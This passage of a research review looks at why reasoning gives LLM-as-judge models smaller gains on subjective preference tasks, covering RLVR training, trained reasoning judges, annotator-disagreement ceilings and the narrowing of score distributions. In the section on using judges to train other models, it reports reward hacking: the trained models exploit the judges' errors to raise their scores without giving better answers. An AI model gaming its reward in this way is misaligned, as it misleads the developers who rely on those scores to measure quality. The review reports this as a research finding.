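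A judge usually tries to pick the answer that most people prefer, not to estimate how people divide. When Ni and colleagues repeatedly asked models for the most likely human label and used the answers to predict the majority, the R1 models did better than the ordinary ones in 62.5% of comparisons. On preferences between chatbot answers, no kind of reasoning had a clear advantage. When the models estimated how people divided, with no examples in the prompt, the average F1 for the majority label was 0.718 for ordinary models without reasoning, 0.677 for the same models with it and 0.705 for the R1 models. Training on checkable problems may therefore make a judge worse at noticing disagreement without making it worse at predicting the majority.

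### One model as a judge before and after training

The best test of the training explanation would compare the same model's judging before and after RLVR. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, did this for mathematics. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 by RLVR to solve problems. Separately, they trained the same starting models to mark their own solutions as correct or incorrect, rewarding each correct verdict. All the models then judged solutions written by another model.

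| Judge | Before training | After training to solve | After training to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.58% | 45.95% | 62.31% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.82% | 55.19% | 65.69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.46% | 68.84% | 69.50% |

Training the models to solve maths problems made one a better judge, made another worse and left the third unchanged, and the average change was close to zero. This undermines the assumption that habits learned by solving problems help a model judge solutions, since they didn't reliably help even within mathematics. Training the models to verify solutions improved all three as judges and made them about as good at solving problems as the models trained to solve them.

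*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) suggests one way that training on mathematics could make a model a worse judge. Reinforcement learning made very small models trained on multiplication reject fewer correct steps but accept more wrong ones. A model whose steps are usually right can earn more reward by accepting them, but the same leniency is a fault in a judge that has to find other models' mistakes.

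These are small models, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that their result holds for larger ones. The 7B judge gained 4.4 points, so transfer may grow with model size. But their result weakens the case that RLVR caused the large gains that the Qwen3 judges get from reasoning on mathematics and code. Those judges may have learned their checking skills from the larger models they imitated, or from other parts of their training.

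There doesn't seem to be a published comparison of how a model judges open-ended answers just before and just after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics and code. In such a comparison, both versions would judge the same pairs of answers, some verifiable and some labelled by preference, with brief and with long reasoning. Both would need to use the same number of tokens for long reasoning, because RLVR tends to make responses longer. A third version, trained for as many steps with a preference reward on chat, would show whether any change comes from what the training rewarded or from reinforcement learning in general.

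Yin and colleagues' models meet part of this description, since they share a starting point and differ only in their prompts and rewards. Running them as judges would be an easy first step, although they were not trained to reason at length. If long reasoning helped the version trained on mathematics more than it helped the starting model on verifiable pairs, but not on preference pairs, that would give the training explanation support it now lacks. If it helped that version more on both kinds of pairs, the gap on subjective tasks would need another explanation.

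## Judges trained to reason about preferences

Since 2025, several groups have trained judges to reason about preferences, which makes it possible to test two explanations for why reasoning does little on subjective tasks. If the reason is that judges learned to reason on mathematics and code, this training should help. It should hardly help if the reason is that people disagree, because it can't teach a judge which way one particular reader will vote.

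Higher accuracy after training doesn't prove that a judge reasons better, because it could have just learned what the labellers like. Some of these studies, unlike the Netflix study, compare two judges trained on the same labels, one that reasons before its verdict and one that doesn't.

### How a preference becomes a reward

The method is RLVR with a preference label in place of the correct answer. Suppose a reader preferred a rhymed poem about snow to an unrhymed one. The judge writes eight evaluations of the two poems and chooses the rhymed one in five of them. A program compares each verdict with the label and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the judge more likely to reason as it did in those five evaluations.

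As in the Netflix study, a judge can earn the reward by guessing, since a guess between two candidates matches the label half the time. Training can therefore strengthen useful habits only if they lead to verdicts that match the labels over many pairs.

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a more detailed reward. The judge scores both candidates from 1 to 10. It earns 1 point for following the format, 2 for ranking the candidates as the label does, up to 1 for scores close to the label's, and 0.2 for a gap between the candidates at least as wide as the label's. If the label's scores are 8 and 4, a judge that gives 8 and 3 earns 1 + 2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.8. A judge that ranks the candidates wrongly loses 1.5 points, so one that gives 4 and 8 earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

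The JudgeLRM labels came from GPT-4. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead created pairs of answers in which one should be worse by design. For 17,000 real chat requests, a model altered the request and answered the altered version, which should give a worse answer to the original request than a direct reply would. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was one with the wrong result. The judge's choices can therefore be checked even on chat requests, but those pairs mainly teach it to notice when an answer misses the request, which is only part of what people care about.

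### Votes and correct answers

Whitehouse and colleagues tested their J1 judges on 10,200 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, and on 12,700 pairs where one answer is correct. They trained the judges from the ordinary Llama models in the table.

| Judge | Agreement with votes | Accuracy on correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.4% | 54.7% |
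| J1, 8B | 60.3% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| J1, 70B | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0% | 76.5% |

The 8B judge gained about as much on votes as on correctness. The 70B judge gained 7.2 points on correctness overall and 12.9 on the mathematics problems alone, but it gained only 0.4 on votes, which could easily be chance.

An agreement ceiling would produce this pattern. The stronger judges all agree with 66–68% of the votes, and a conventional reward model, which gives a score without reasoning, agrees with 68.3%. But J1's training data contained no information about how people vote, so the training explanation doesn't predict a large gain on votes either.

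On RewardBench, training improved J1 at least as much outside mathematics and code as within them. The 70B judge's accuracy rose from 77.4% to 90.1% on Chat Hard (56% fewer errors), from 77.6% to 91.9% on safety (64% fewer) and from 89.6% to 94.9% on mathematics and code (51% fewer). J1 also beat the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on Chat Hard and safety, but DeepSeek-R1 was better on mathematics and code. This favours the training explanation, since each model beat the other on the kind of task its training emphasised.

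J1's RewardBench scores may be inflated, because Whitehouse and colleagues chose the final version of each judge by its overall accuracy on that benchmark. They also didn't train a judge on the same pairs to give verdicts without reasoning, so the improvement could come from the pairs rather than the reasoning.

### Training with and without reasoning

The JudgeLRM study includes a comparison judge with the same starting model and training set, but this judge did no long reasoning and learned by supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested both judges on about 1,000 comparisons labelled by people. At 7B, the untrained model had an F1 score of 59.8, the fine-tuned judge 68.0 and JudgeLRM 75.1. At 3B, the scores were 51.6, 66.1 and 72.1. Although JudgeLRM learned only from GPT-4's labels, it also became better at predicting human labels.

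To test whether reasoning explained the advantage, they divided the comparisons into five categories by the kind of app each request involved, then prompted a model to rate how much reasoning each comparison required. The last two columns give differences in F1 for the 7B judges.

| Category | Comparisons | Share needing reasoning | Fine-tuned judge's gain over untrained | JudgeLRM's advantage over fine-tuned |
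|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 105 | 6.67% | 15.17 | −0.02 |
| Social and professional networks | 104 | 11.54% | 8.35 | 1.72 |
| Search and information | 108 | 18.52% | 14.05 | 2.30 |
| Everyday tasks | 190 | 24.21% | 3.60 | 4.26 |
| Entertainment and media | 195 | 28.72% | 5.57 | 4.49 |

Fine-tuning helped less in categories where a larger share of comparisons needed reasoning. On the fitted line, the gain from fine-tuning is about 4 points smaller when that share is 10 percentage points higher (slope −0.41), and the line accounts for about half of the variation between categories (R² = 0.53). JudgeLRM's advantage over the fine-tuned judge grows with the share (slope 0.20, R² = 0.95).

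Each line is fitted to only five categories. A fit as close as the first would arise by chance about one time in six. The second is much less likely to be chance, but it doesn't mean that reinforcement learning helped most where reasoning mattered most. JudgeLRM's total gain over the untrained model, which is the sum of the last two columns, also tends to fall as the share rises. Its slope is about −0.21, so reinforcement learning weakened the trend but didn't reverse it.

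A comparison that needs reasoning isn't necessarily verifiable. The rating model scored the need for reasoning at 7 out of 10 for a comparison of study notes on American history, but only 3 for a comparison of two answers to the equation x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0. Its output described x = 2 as easy to recognise as correct. In fact, x = 2 makes the left side −20, and the only real solution is 4. The ratings therefore can't show whether JudgeLRM's advantage is on verifiable questions or subjective ones.

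In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison, using 32B judges based on Qwen2.5. Their reasoning judge first classifies the request. If it involves mathematics, code or similar reasoning, the judge solves the problem itself before comparing the candidate responses. For chat, it writes its own criteria and applies them. Before reinforcement learning, the judge learned to imitate about 8,700 evaluations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first versions, but roughly a quarter reached the wrong verdict, mostly on harder chat tasks, so OpenAI's o3 was given the correct verdicts and rewrote those evaluations.

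Other versions, trained on the same data, give only the verdict. The table includes two more benchmarks. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle errors and is not swayed by an appealing style, and RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 kinds of real-world request.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Example evaluations, then verdicts only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
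| Example evaluations, then reinforcement learning with reasoning | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

Reasoning adds 7.1 points on RMB but only 3.7 on RM-Bench, which Chen, Li and colleagues consider the most reasoning-intensive of the three benchmarks. This reverses the usual gap. The training explanation would allow such a reversal once a judge has practised reasoning about helpfulness.

It is less clear whether reasoning improved the judge or only kept training from making it worse. A 72B Qwen2 model that wasn't trained as a judge scored 72.3 on RMB, and training on verdicts alone gave a slightly lower score with the full dataset than with about 9,000 examples. Verdict-only training may therefore have made the judge worse. The RMB results don't include a score for the untrained 32B model, which would show whether it did.

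### Starting from a mathematical reasoner

RM-R1 also offers a test of whether earlier training on mathematics and code helps a judge of open-ended answers. Some judges started from ordinary Qwen2.5 models and others from models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. All then underwent reinforcement learning on preference data, about two-thirds of which was mathematics, code or other reasoning. The judges were scored on RM-Bench.

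| Size | Starting model | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Ordinary | 66.6 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 92.6 |
| 7B | Reasoning | 64.0 | 83.9 | 56.2 | 85.3 |
| 14B | Ordinary | 75.6 | 75.4 | 60.6 | 93.6 |
| 14B | Reasoning | 71.8 | 90.5 | 69.5 | 94.1 |
| 32B | Ordinary | 75.3 | 80.2 | 66.8 | 93.9 |
| 32B | Reasoning | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 |

At every size, the judge that started from a reasoning model was much better on mathematics and slightly worse on chat than the judge that started from an ordinary model. The chat results come from only 129 questions, but the overall pattern fits the training explanation well. The two groups also differ in that only the judges that started from ordinary models learned from the evaluations by Claude and o3.

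The difference is much larger on creative writing. *Beyond Correctness* tested three RM-R1 judges on its own dataset, WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of stories, poems, advertisements and other pieces. An automatic filter removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The dataset includes a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

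| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward models, average of four | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| RM-R1, 7B, from a reasoning model | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1, 14B, from a reasoning model | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1, 7B, from an ordinary model | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The general-purpose judges averaged 53.9%, and the best of them reached 68.7% in English. The 81.8% accuracy that the paper's abstract reports for reward models that reason is one judge's result in one language. The three RM-R1 judges average about 65% across both languages.

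If the 81.8% holds up, the agreement ceiling is far above the general-purpose judges' average. The result would also suggest that what a judge has learned to reason about matters more than whether it reasons. But the same judge scored only 66.6 on chat in RM-Bench, so its success on creative writing needs replication. *Beyond Correctness* doesn't report how the underlying Qwen model did before it was trained as a judge, or after training on verdicts alone.

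Two of the ordinary reward models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, probably because of a copying error, so the 52.3% average may be wrong. The lengths of the preferred English texts also vary about three times as much as those of the rejected ones, so length could still help a judge guess which text was preferred, despite efforts to remove such clues from the dataset.

### Learning one model's preferences

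In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), from Meta and Yale, removed human disagreement by treating the open model gpt-oss-120b as a "gold standard" whose verdicts are correct by definition. That model scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale of 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 examples for training Qwen3 judges.

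The judges without reasoning learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges first imitated both the reasoning and the scores of gpt-oss-120b, and then had reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = 1 − (judge's score − gold-standard score)² ÷ 81

If the gold standard gives an answer 9, a judge that gives it 7 earns 0.95 and one that gives it 0 earns nothing.

Liu and colleagues measured how well the judges matched the gold standard with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

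alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical scores, disagreement is the average squared difference between the two scores. If that average is 1 between the judge and the gold standard, and would be 8 if their scores were paired at random, alpha is 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

Before training, reasoning improved agreement with the gold standard for every Qwen3 model except the smallest, which often skipped its reasoning. Training made the difference much smaller. It raised the agreement of the 14B judge without reasoning from 0.417 to 0.878, close to the 0.893 of the trained 8B reasoning judge. The untrained judge therefore mostly lacked familiarity with the gold standard's preferences, which it could learn without reasoning.

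For judges that compare two answers, the gap in accuracy hardly narrowed. These figures are for Qwen3-8B:

| Judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.8% | 85.0% | 5.2 points |
| After training | 90.0% | 94.8% | 4.8 points |

If the training explanation is right, the difference should have grown. It didn't grow in percentage points, but the trained judges had fewer errors left to correct. Reasoning removed about 26% of the errors before training and 48% after, so in that sense it became more useful.

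Part of this benefit depended on copying the gold standard's reasoning, which the judges without reasoning never saw. When Liu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and used only reinforcement learning on the scores, the 8B judge's alpha fell from 0.893 to 0.860, and the 4B judge's fell from 0.859 to 0.851. People's preference labels don't usually include their reasoning, so a judge trained on those labels might not gain as much.

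### Using the judges to train other models

Liu and colleagues then used the judges' scores as rewards for three small models that were learning to answer requests. When the judges didn't reason, the models' scores from the judge kept rising, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a judge's mistakes instead of improving its answers. Larger judges of this kind delayed it but didn't prevent it. With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising.

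Agreement on a fixed test set didn't predict how well a judge would work in training. Liu and colleagues gave the 14B judge without reasoning a set of criteria for each request, written by gpt-oss-120b. This raised its alpha to 0.897, slightly above the 8B reasoning judge's, but gpt-oss-120b still gave low scores to the models trained with it. A likely reason is that a test set contains mostly ordinary answers, which a judge may score accurately, while training pushes a model towards whichever answers its judge overrates.

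How the judge had learned to reason also mattered. Models trained with judges that had themselves been trained only by reinforcement learning showed the same reward hacking as those trained with judges that didn't reason. Judges that had learned to reason more briefly also gave weaker results on average. Low-effort judges wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning, compared with 982 for high-effort judges.

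The models trained with reasoning judges also learned to get high scores from the gold standard, gpt-oss-120b, without giving good answers, so a high score didn't prove that an answer was good. The reasoning judges had become better at predicting gpt-oss-120b's verdicts, including ones that a person would reject.

A judge may gain much less agreement with people than with a model. In the J1 tests, GPT-4o agreed with 67.1% of people's votes. If gpt-oss-120b did about as well, and a judge's disagreements with gpt-oss-120b were unrelated to that model's disagreements with the votes, the trained reasoning judge's 4.8-point advantage in agreement with gpt-oss-120b would shrink to about 1.6 points in agreement with those votes.

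## Human disagreement as a limit on measurable gains

According to the agreement-ceiling explanation, reasoning improves judgments on subjective tasks, but disagreement between annotators hides the improvement. How much it can hide depends on how often annotators disagree and how close judges already are to the ceiling.

### How much of a gain the labels hide

As before, let *e* be the probability that a label departs from the majority preference. If *t* is the judge's true accuracy, the probability that it picks the majority's answer, then

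measured accuracy = *e* + *t*(1 − 2*e*)

A perfect judge (*t* = 1) scores 1 − *e*, the agreement ceiling. Any measured gain is (1 − 2*e*) times the true gain.

Nobody can observe *e* directly, but the rate *A* at which two annotators agree reveals it. They agree when both follow the majority preference or both depart from it, so

*A* = (1 − *e*)² + *e*², which rearranges to (1 − 2*e*)² = 2*A* − 1

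If two annotators agree on 66% of pairs, (1 − 2*e*)² is 0.32, so 1 − 2*e* is about 0.57 and each annotator's error rate, *e*, is about 0.22. The ceiling on measured accuracy is then about 78%, and a true gain of 10 points appears as a gain of about 5.7 points.

The ceiling is higher than the 66% agreement between annotators because that figure reflects noise from both annotators, and a perfect judge would add none. Researchers often overlook this. For example, *Can LLMs Grade Short-Answer Reading Comprehension Questions* (2023) calls agreement between human raters effectively a ceiling for a model, but then reports that GPT-4 agreed with the reference grades more often than expert raters did.

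Shrinkage alone can't explain why Whitehouse and colleagues' 70B judge gained 7.2 points on correctness but only 0.4 on people's votes. For a true gain of 7.2 points to appear as 0.4, 1 − 2*e* would have to be about 0.06. No judge could then agree with more than 53% of votes, but this one agreed with 66%. If noise is equal on every pair, human disagreement could explain the result only if the judge was already close to the ceiling before training.

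### When some pairs divide people more than others

Noise is unlikely to be equal on every pair, since people should disagree more when two answers are close in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators in this way:

probability of choosing the better answer = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × difference in quality))

With β = 1, an annotator picks the better answer 95% of the time when the difference in quality is 3, 73% when it is 1, and half the time when there is no difference.

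Language models also agree less with people on material that people disagree about. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of text classification, the average agreement of 13 models with a held-out annotator fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones.

Unequal noise lowers the ceiling. Suppose people split evenly on 68% of pairs and agree completely on the other 32%. Two annotators still agree 66% of the time, because they agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the others. But a perfect judge now scores only 66% as well, since no verdict can match more than half of the labels on an evenly split pair. For a given *A*, the ceiling therefore lies somewhere between two values:

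*A* ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2*A* − 1)) ÷ 2

With 66% agreement, the ceiling is between 66% and 78%. It is 78% when noise is equal on every pair, and 66% when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split.

Measured gains also depend on which pairs reasoning helps with, because an improvement shows in full when human raters are unanimous and not at all when they are evenly split.

A common remedy is to collect several labels per pair and use the majority. With equal noise and *e* = 0.22, the majority of three annotators is wrong with probability 3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³, or about 12%. This raises the ceiling from 78% to 88%, and a true gain of 10 points is measured as 7.6. Five annotators raise the ceiling to 93% and the measured gain to 8.6 points. On evenly split pairs, however, the majority of any odd number of annotators is still equally likely to favor either option.

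*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI study, provides a rough test of how equal the noise is across comparisons. Single labels agreed with the researchers' choices 72% of the time, and the majority label of three annotators agreed 77% of the time. If the noise were equal on every comparison, and researchers and annotators were equally noisy, the majority label would agree about 78% of the time. If annotators were either unanimous or evenly split on every comparison, using the majority label would not raise agreement. The noise in this study seems closer to equal, although the researchers' agreement with each other still ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest.

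Majority labels help less when there are only two annotators. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), the two experts disagree 50.1% of the time, so a tie-breaking rule determines the "majority" for about half the pairs.

### How often people agree

Two people typically agree on about 70–80% of comparisons between open-ended answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, whose labels OpenAI did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. In Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench data, people agreed on 81% of first-turn comparisons when neither person declared a tie. Including ties lowers the figure to 63%, but the formula above doesn't apply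 to that figure because ties add a third possible verdict.

Experts disagree too. In *GDPval* (2025), professionals comparing pieces of work from their own occupations agreed 71% of the time, even though they spent more than an hour on each comparison on average. Agreement can be much lower on matters of taste. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people comparing the persuasiveness of arguments agreed only 56% of the time.

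People agree much more often when a criterion is specific. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), two people judging whether a response broke a particular rule agreed 88.9% of the time. In *MKA* (2026), experts agreed on 99.8% of verdicts about objective criteria, such as whether a computed value was within tolerance.

The table shows what these rates imply, treating every verdict as a choice between two options. The fourth column assumes equal noise.

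| Source | Material | Agreement between two people | True gain of 10 points shows as | Possible ceiling | Judge's agreement with a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Persuasiveness | 56% | 3.5 | 56–67% | Not comparable |
| *GDPval* | Professional work | 71% | 6.5 | 71–82% | 66% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Answers to requests | 72.6% | 6.7 | 73–84% | Not given |
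| Zheng and colleagues | Chat, without ties | 81% | 7.9 | 81–89% | 85% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Specific rules | 88.9% | 8.8 | 89–94% | 86.7% |
| *MKA* | Objective criteria | 99.8% | 10.0 | 99.8–99.9% | 96.2% |

The contrast with mathematics and code is less clear when people give an overall preference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports strong agreement on general requests as well as on code and other technical subjects, with a weighted kappa above 0.8 for every subset. Weighted kappa corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The annotation company may have trained its annotators to give decisive verdicts, which could raise agreement even if their tastes were no more alike.

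Published agreement rates can also depend on which examples a dataset leaves out. The standard release of HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the series, excludes examples with high disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) restored them and reported a weighted kappa of only 0.389 on HelpSteer2, and 0.268 on MultiPref.

### Carelessness and differences in taste

An annotator may disagree with the majority by mistake or because of a real difference in taste, and both lower *A* in the same way. If the disagreement comes from mistakes, more labels will reveal an answer that nearly everyone would accept on reflection. If it comes from taste, more labels will show which answer is more popular, but the people who preferred the other one were not wrong. A judge could then exceed the ceiling for individual readers only if it had some information about the reader.

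*Diverging Preferences* offers the most detailed evidence on the causes of disagreement. It counts a pair of responses as divergent when annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 are divergent. Three of the researchers examined 50 divergent pairs from each dataset and recorded every likely cause of each disagreement.

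| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The errors in the table are errors in the answers, which one annotator may notice and another may miss or consider unimportant. Checking by a reasoning judge should help most on pairs with these errors.

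But the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers without asking the annotators. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so some of the disagreements attributed to style could have come from careless choices.

Other evidence suggests that many choices are not firm. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. When Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4's reasons for disagreeing with them, the people called its judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some people may have noticed something they had missed, while others may have deferred to a colleague or a confident explanation.

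### Whether judges have reached the ceiling

Human disagreement can hide a gain completely only if judges are already close to the ceiling it sets. GPT-4 comes close on MT-Bench, where it agreed with people 85% of the time and the ceiling is at most 89%. But the 85% excludes ties and comparisons where GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers were swapped, together about a third of the total, and the remaining comparisons are probably easier to judge.

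The other judges in the table have more room to improve. The automated grader in *GDPval* is only 5 points below the experts' agreement with each other, but it could be as much as 16 points below the ceiling. The judge in *MKA* disagrees with people on nearly 4% of criteria, although people almost never disagree with each other.

The persuasiveness judge in *STATe-of-Thoughts* matched 72% of majority verdicts, while two people agreed with each other 56% of the time. Comparing these figures unfairly favors the judge, because a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's choice. A perfect judge would match nearly all majority verdicts if there were enough voters, so 72% may still leave considerable room for improvement.

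*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing every judge with individual people. Five models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, scored the same 1,182 answers as three people, in eight Indian languages. The paper classifies two of the three scoring criteria as subjective. The third, task quality, had verifiable requirements.

They report correlations, for which the ceiling has the same form as before. If two people's scores have a correlation of *r* and their errors are independent, a perfect judge's scores have a correlation of √*r* with one person's. (For evenly balanced two-option labels, *r* is 2*A* − 1.) The last two columns use this formula.

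| Criterion | Between two people | Between judge and person | Highest possible for a judge | Share of the highest reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.60 | 35% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.69 | 61% |

The judges are furthest from the ceiling on the subjective criteria, the opposite of what the explanation requires. They agreed with each other on these criteria about as much as people did, so they seem to share standards that people don't hold. The judges may do better in English, and whether an answer contains a hallucination is arguably a factual question. Still, human disagreement explains only part of the shortfall.

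AI judges also made errors of their own on a larger set of preferences. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) tested three models on 27,734 comparisons, after removing questions that require an objective answer. The models agreed with people about 70% of the time and with each other about 80% of the time. The answers appeared in random order, and people chose the second one half the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. Human disagreement can't explain this position bias.

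The best trained judge's large lead on WritingPreferenceBench also suggests that most judges are well below the agreement ceiling. On present evidence, this ceiling reduces measured gains on subjective tasks by perhaps a quarter to a half, but it rarely leaves a judge no room to improve.

### Why noise doesn't turn a gain into a loss

The main objection to this explanation is that noise from human disagreement can only shrink a true gain, but reasoning lowered the judges' scores on several of the Netflix tasks.

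A true gain can still appear as a loss by chance, and label noise makes this more likely. Suppose reasoning changes the verdict on 100 of 1,000 pairs and produces a true gain of 2 points. The measured gain has a standard error of about 1 point, so even with perfect labels, the result would be a loss about one time in 40. If annotators agree with each other 66% of the time, the expected gain shrinks to 1.1 points while the standard error stays about the same, and the result would be a loss about one time in seven. Small losses in single experiments are therefore weak evidence that reasoning does harm, but chance can't easily explain large or repeated losses.

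The argument also assumes that errors in the labels are unrelated to the judge's errors. Suppose hurried annotators choose the longer answer on 10 of 100 pairs, but would reject it on reflection. A judge that also favours length matches all 10 labels. If reasoning corrects this bias, the judge's measured accuracy falls by 10 points even though its true accuracy rises by 10. This could happen with quick votes on a website, but it is less likely where annotators apply written guidelines, as they did at Netflix.

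If neither chance nor a shared bias explains a loss, reasoning must have made the judge's verdicts worse. It could do this by narrowing the range of scores the judge considers, or by making the judge less able to recognise that people disagree.

### How an explanation can narrow a judge's scores

When a model is about to write a score, it assigns a probability to each possible number. Developers usually take the most likely one, but they can also calculate the mean, weighting each score by its probability. Suppose a judge scores two answers separately, and people prefer A:

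| Answer | Probability of 6 | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 30% | 7 | 7.1 |
| B | 40% | 50% | 10% | 7 | 6.7 |

A and B have the same most likely score, but A has the higher mean. Suppose the judge first writes an explanation for each answer and concludes that each is clear but ordinary. The probability of a 7 might rise to 98% for both, with 1% each for 6 and 8. Both means would then be 7.0, and the small preference for A would disappear.

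*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that AI judges' score distributions narrowed when the judges wrote an explanation before scoring. Four models scored answers from 1 to 9, either directly or after a short explanation. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution on RewardBench was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.101 to 0.060.

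The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when the judges scored each answer separately. A tie counts as half right.

| Judge | Score used | Overall, direct | Overall, with explanation | Mathematics and code, direct | Mathematics and code, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Most likely | 84.0% | 85.1% | 80.3% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o | Mean | 88.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Most likely | 72.2% | 69.6% | 64.8% | 60.8% |
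| Llama-3.1-8B | Mean | 79.3% | 72.7% | 81.9% | 70.2% |

Direct scoring beat scoring with an explanation in 30 of 40 cases across all the scoring tests that used the mean, including those in which the judge scored both answers in one prompt. Llama did 6.6 points worse overall when it gave an explanation, so reasoning can make a judge perform worse even when the labels are good.

This doesn't explain why reasoning helps less on subjective tasks, because Llama lost more on mathematics and code (11.7 points) than it did overall. The effect also depends on the format, and explanations usually helped when the judges simply named the better answer, which is the format most measurements of the reasoning gain use. The judges were ordinary models prompted to write short explanations, so judges trained to reason at length may behave differently.

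Averaging scores from several separate explanations might restore some of the lost spread, because each explanation could emphasise different qualities. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, and voting over several reasoned verdicts made the Netflix judge worse.

### Predicting how people will divide

A judge's uncertainty can be a weak sign of human disagreement. Wang and colleagues found a weak correlation on MT-Bench between the spread of a judge's scores and the spread of people's verdicts. If reasoning makes a judge more certain, it could also make the judge worse at recognising pairs of responses that people disagree about.

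Ni and colleagues tested this directly by having ordinary and R1 models estimate how annotators would split. They measured error as the average difference between the predicted and actual shares. If 60% of people prefer an answer and the model predicts 90%, the error is 0.30. The table gives average errors on sets of 200 divisive items, for prompts without examples.

| Material | Ordinary, direct | Ordinary, step-by-step | R1 |
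|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences between chatbot answers | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

The R1 models did worse than ordinary models that reasoned step by step, but on four of the five kinds of material they had smaller errors than ordinary models that answered directly. When the prompts included examples, the R1 models had larger errors than the direct-answering models on four of the five, although the difference on chatbot preferences was only 0.002. These averages don't show that long reasoning is consistently worse than answering directly.

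All the models did poorly in absolute terms. Ni and colleagues chose items on which the minority was between a third and a half of the annotators, so a prediction of 50% would never be off by more than 0.17. Every average error in the table is larger than that. Small models trained on people's labels had errors of only 0.09 to 0.11 on the chatbot preferences, perhaps mainly because they had learned to avoid extreme predictions. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) similarly trains judges to reproduce the distribution of people's verdicts instead of a single score.

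Even when reasoning makes these predictions worse, the judge's accuracy may not change. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A. A judge that predicts 60% and one that predicts 95% will both choose A and match the same labels. Accuracy falls only if the predicted share drops below half, so that the judge chooses B. A measure such as the squared difference between the predicted and actual shares would distinguish the two judges, giving the first an error of 0 and the second about 0.12.

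## How benchmark design shapes the measured gap

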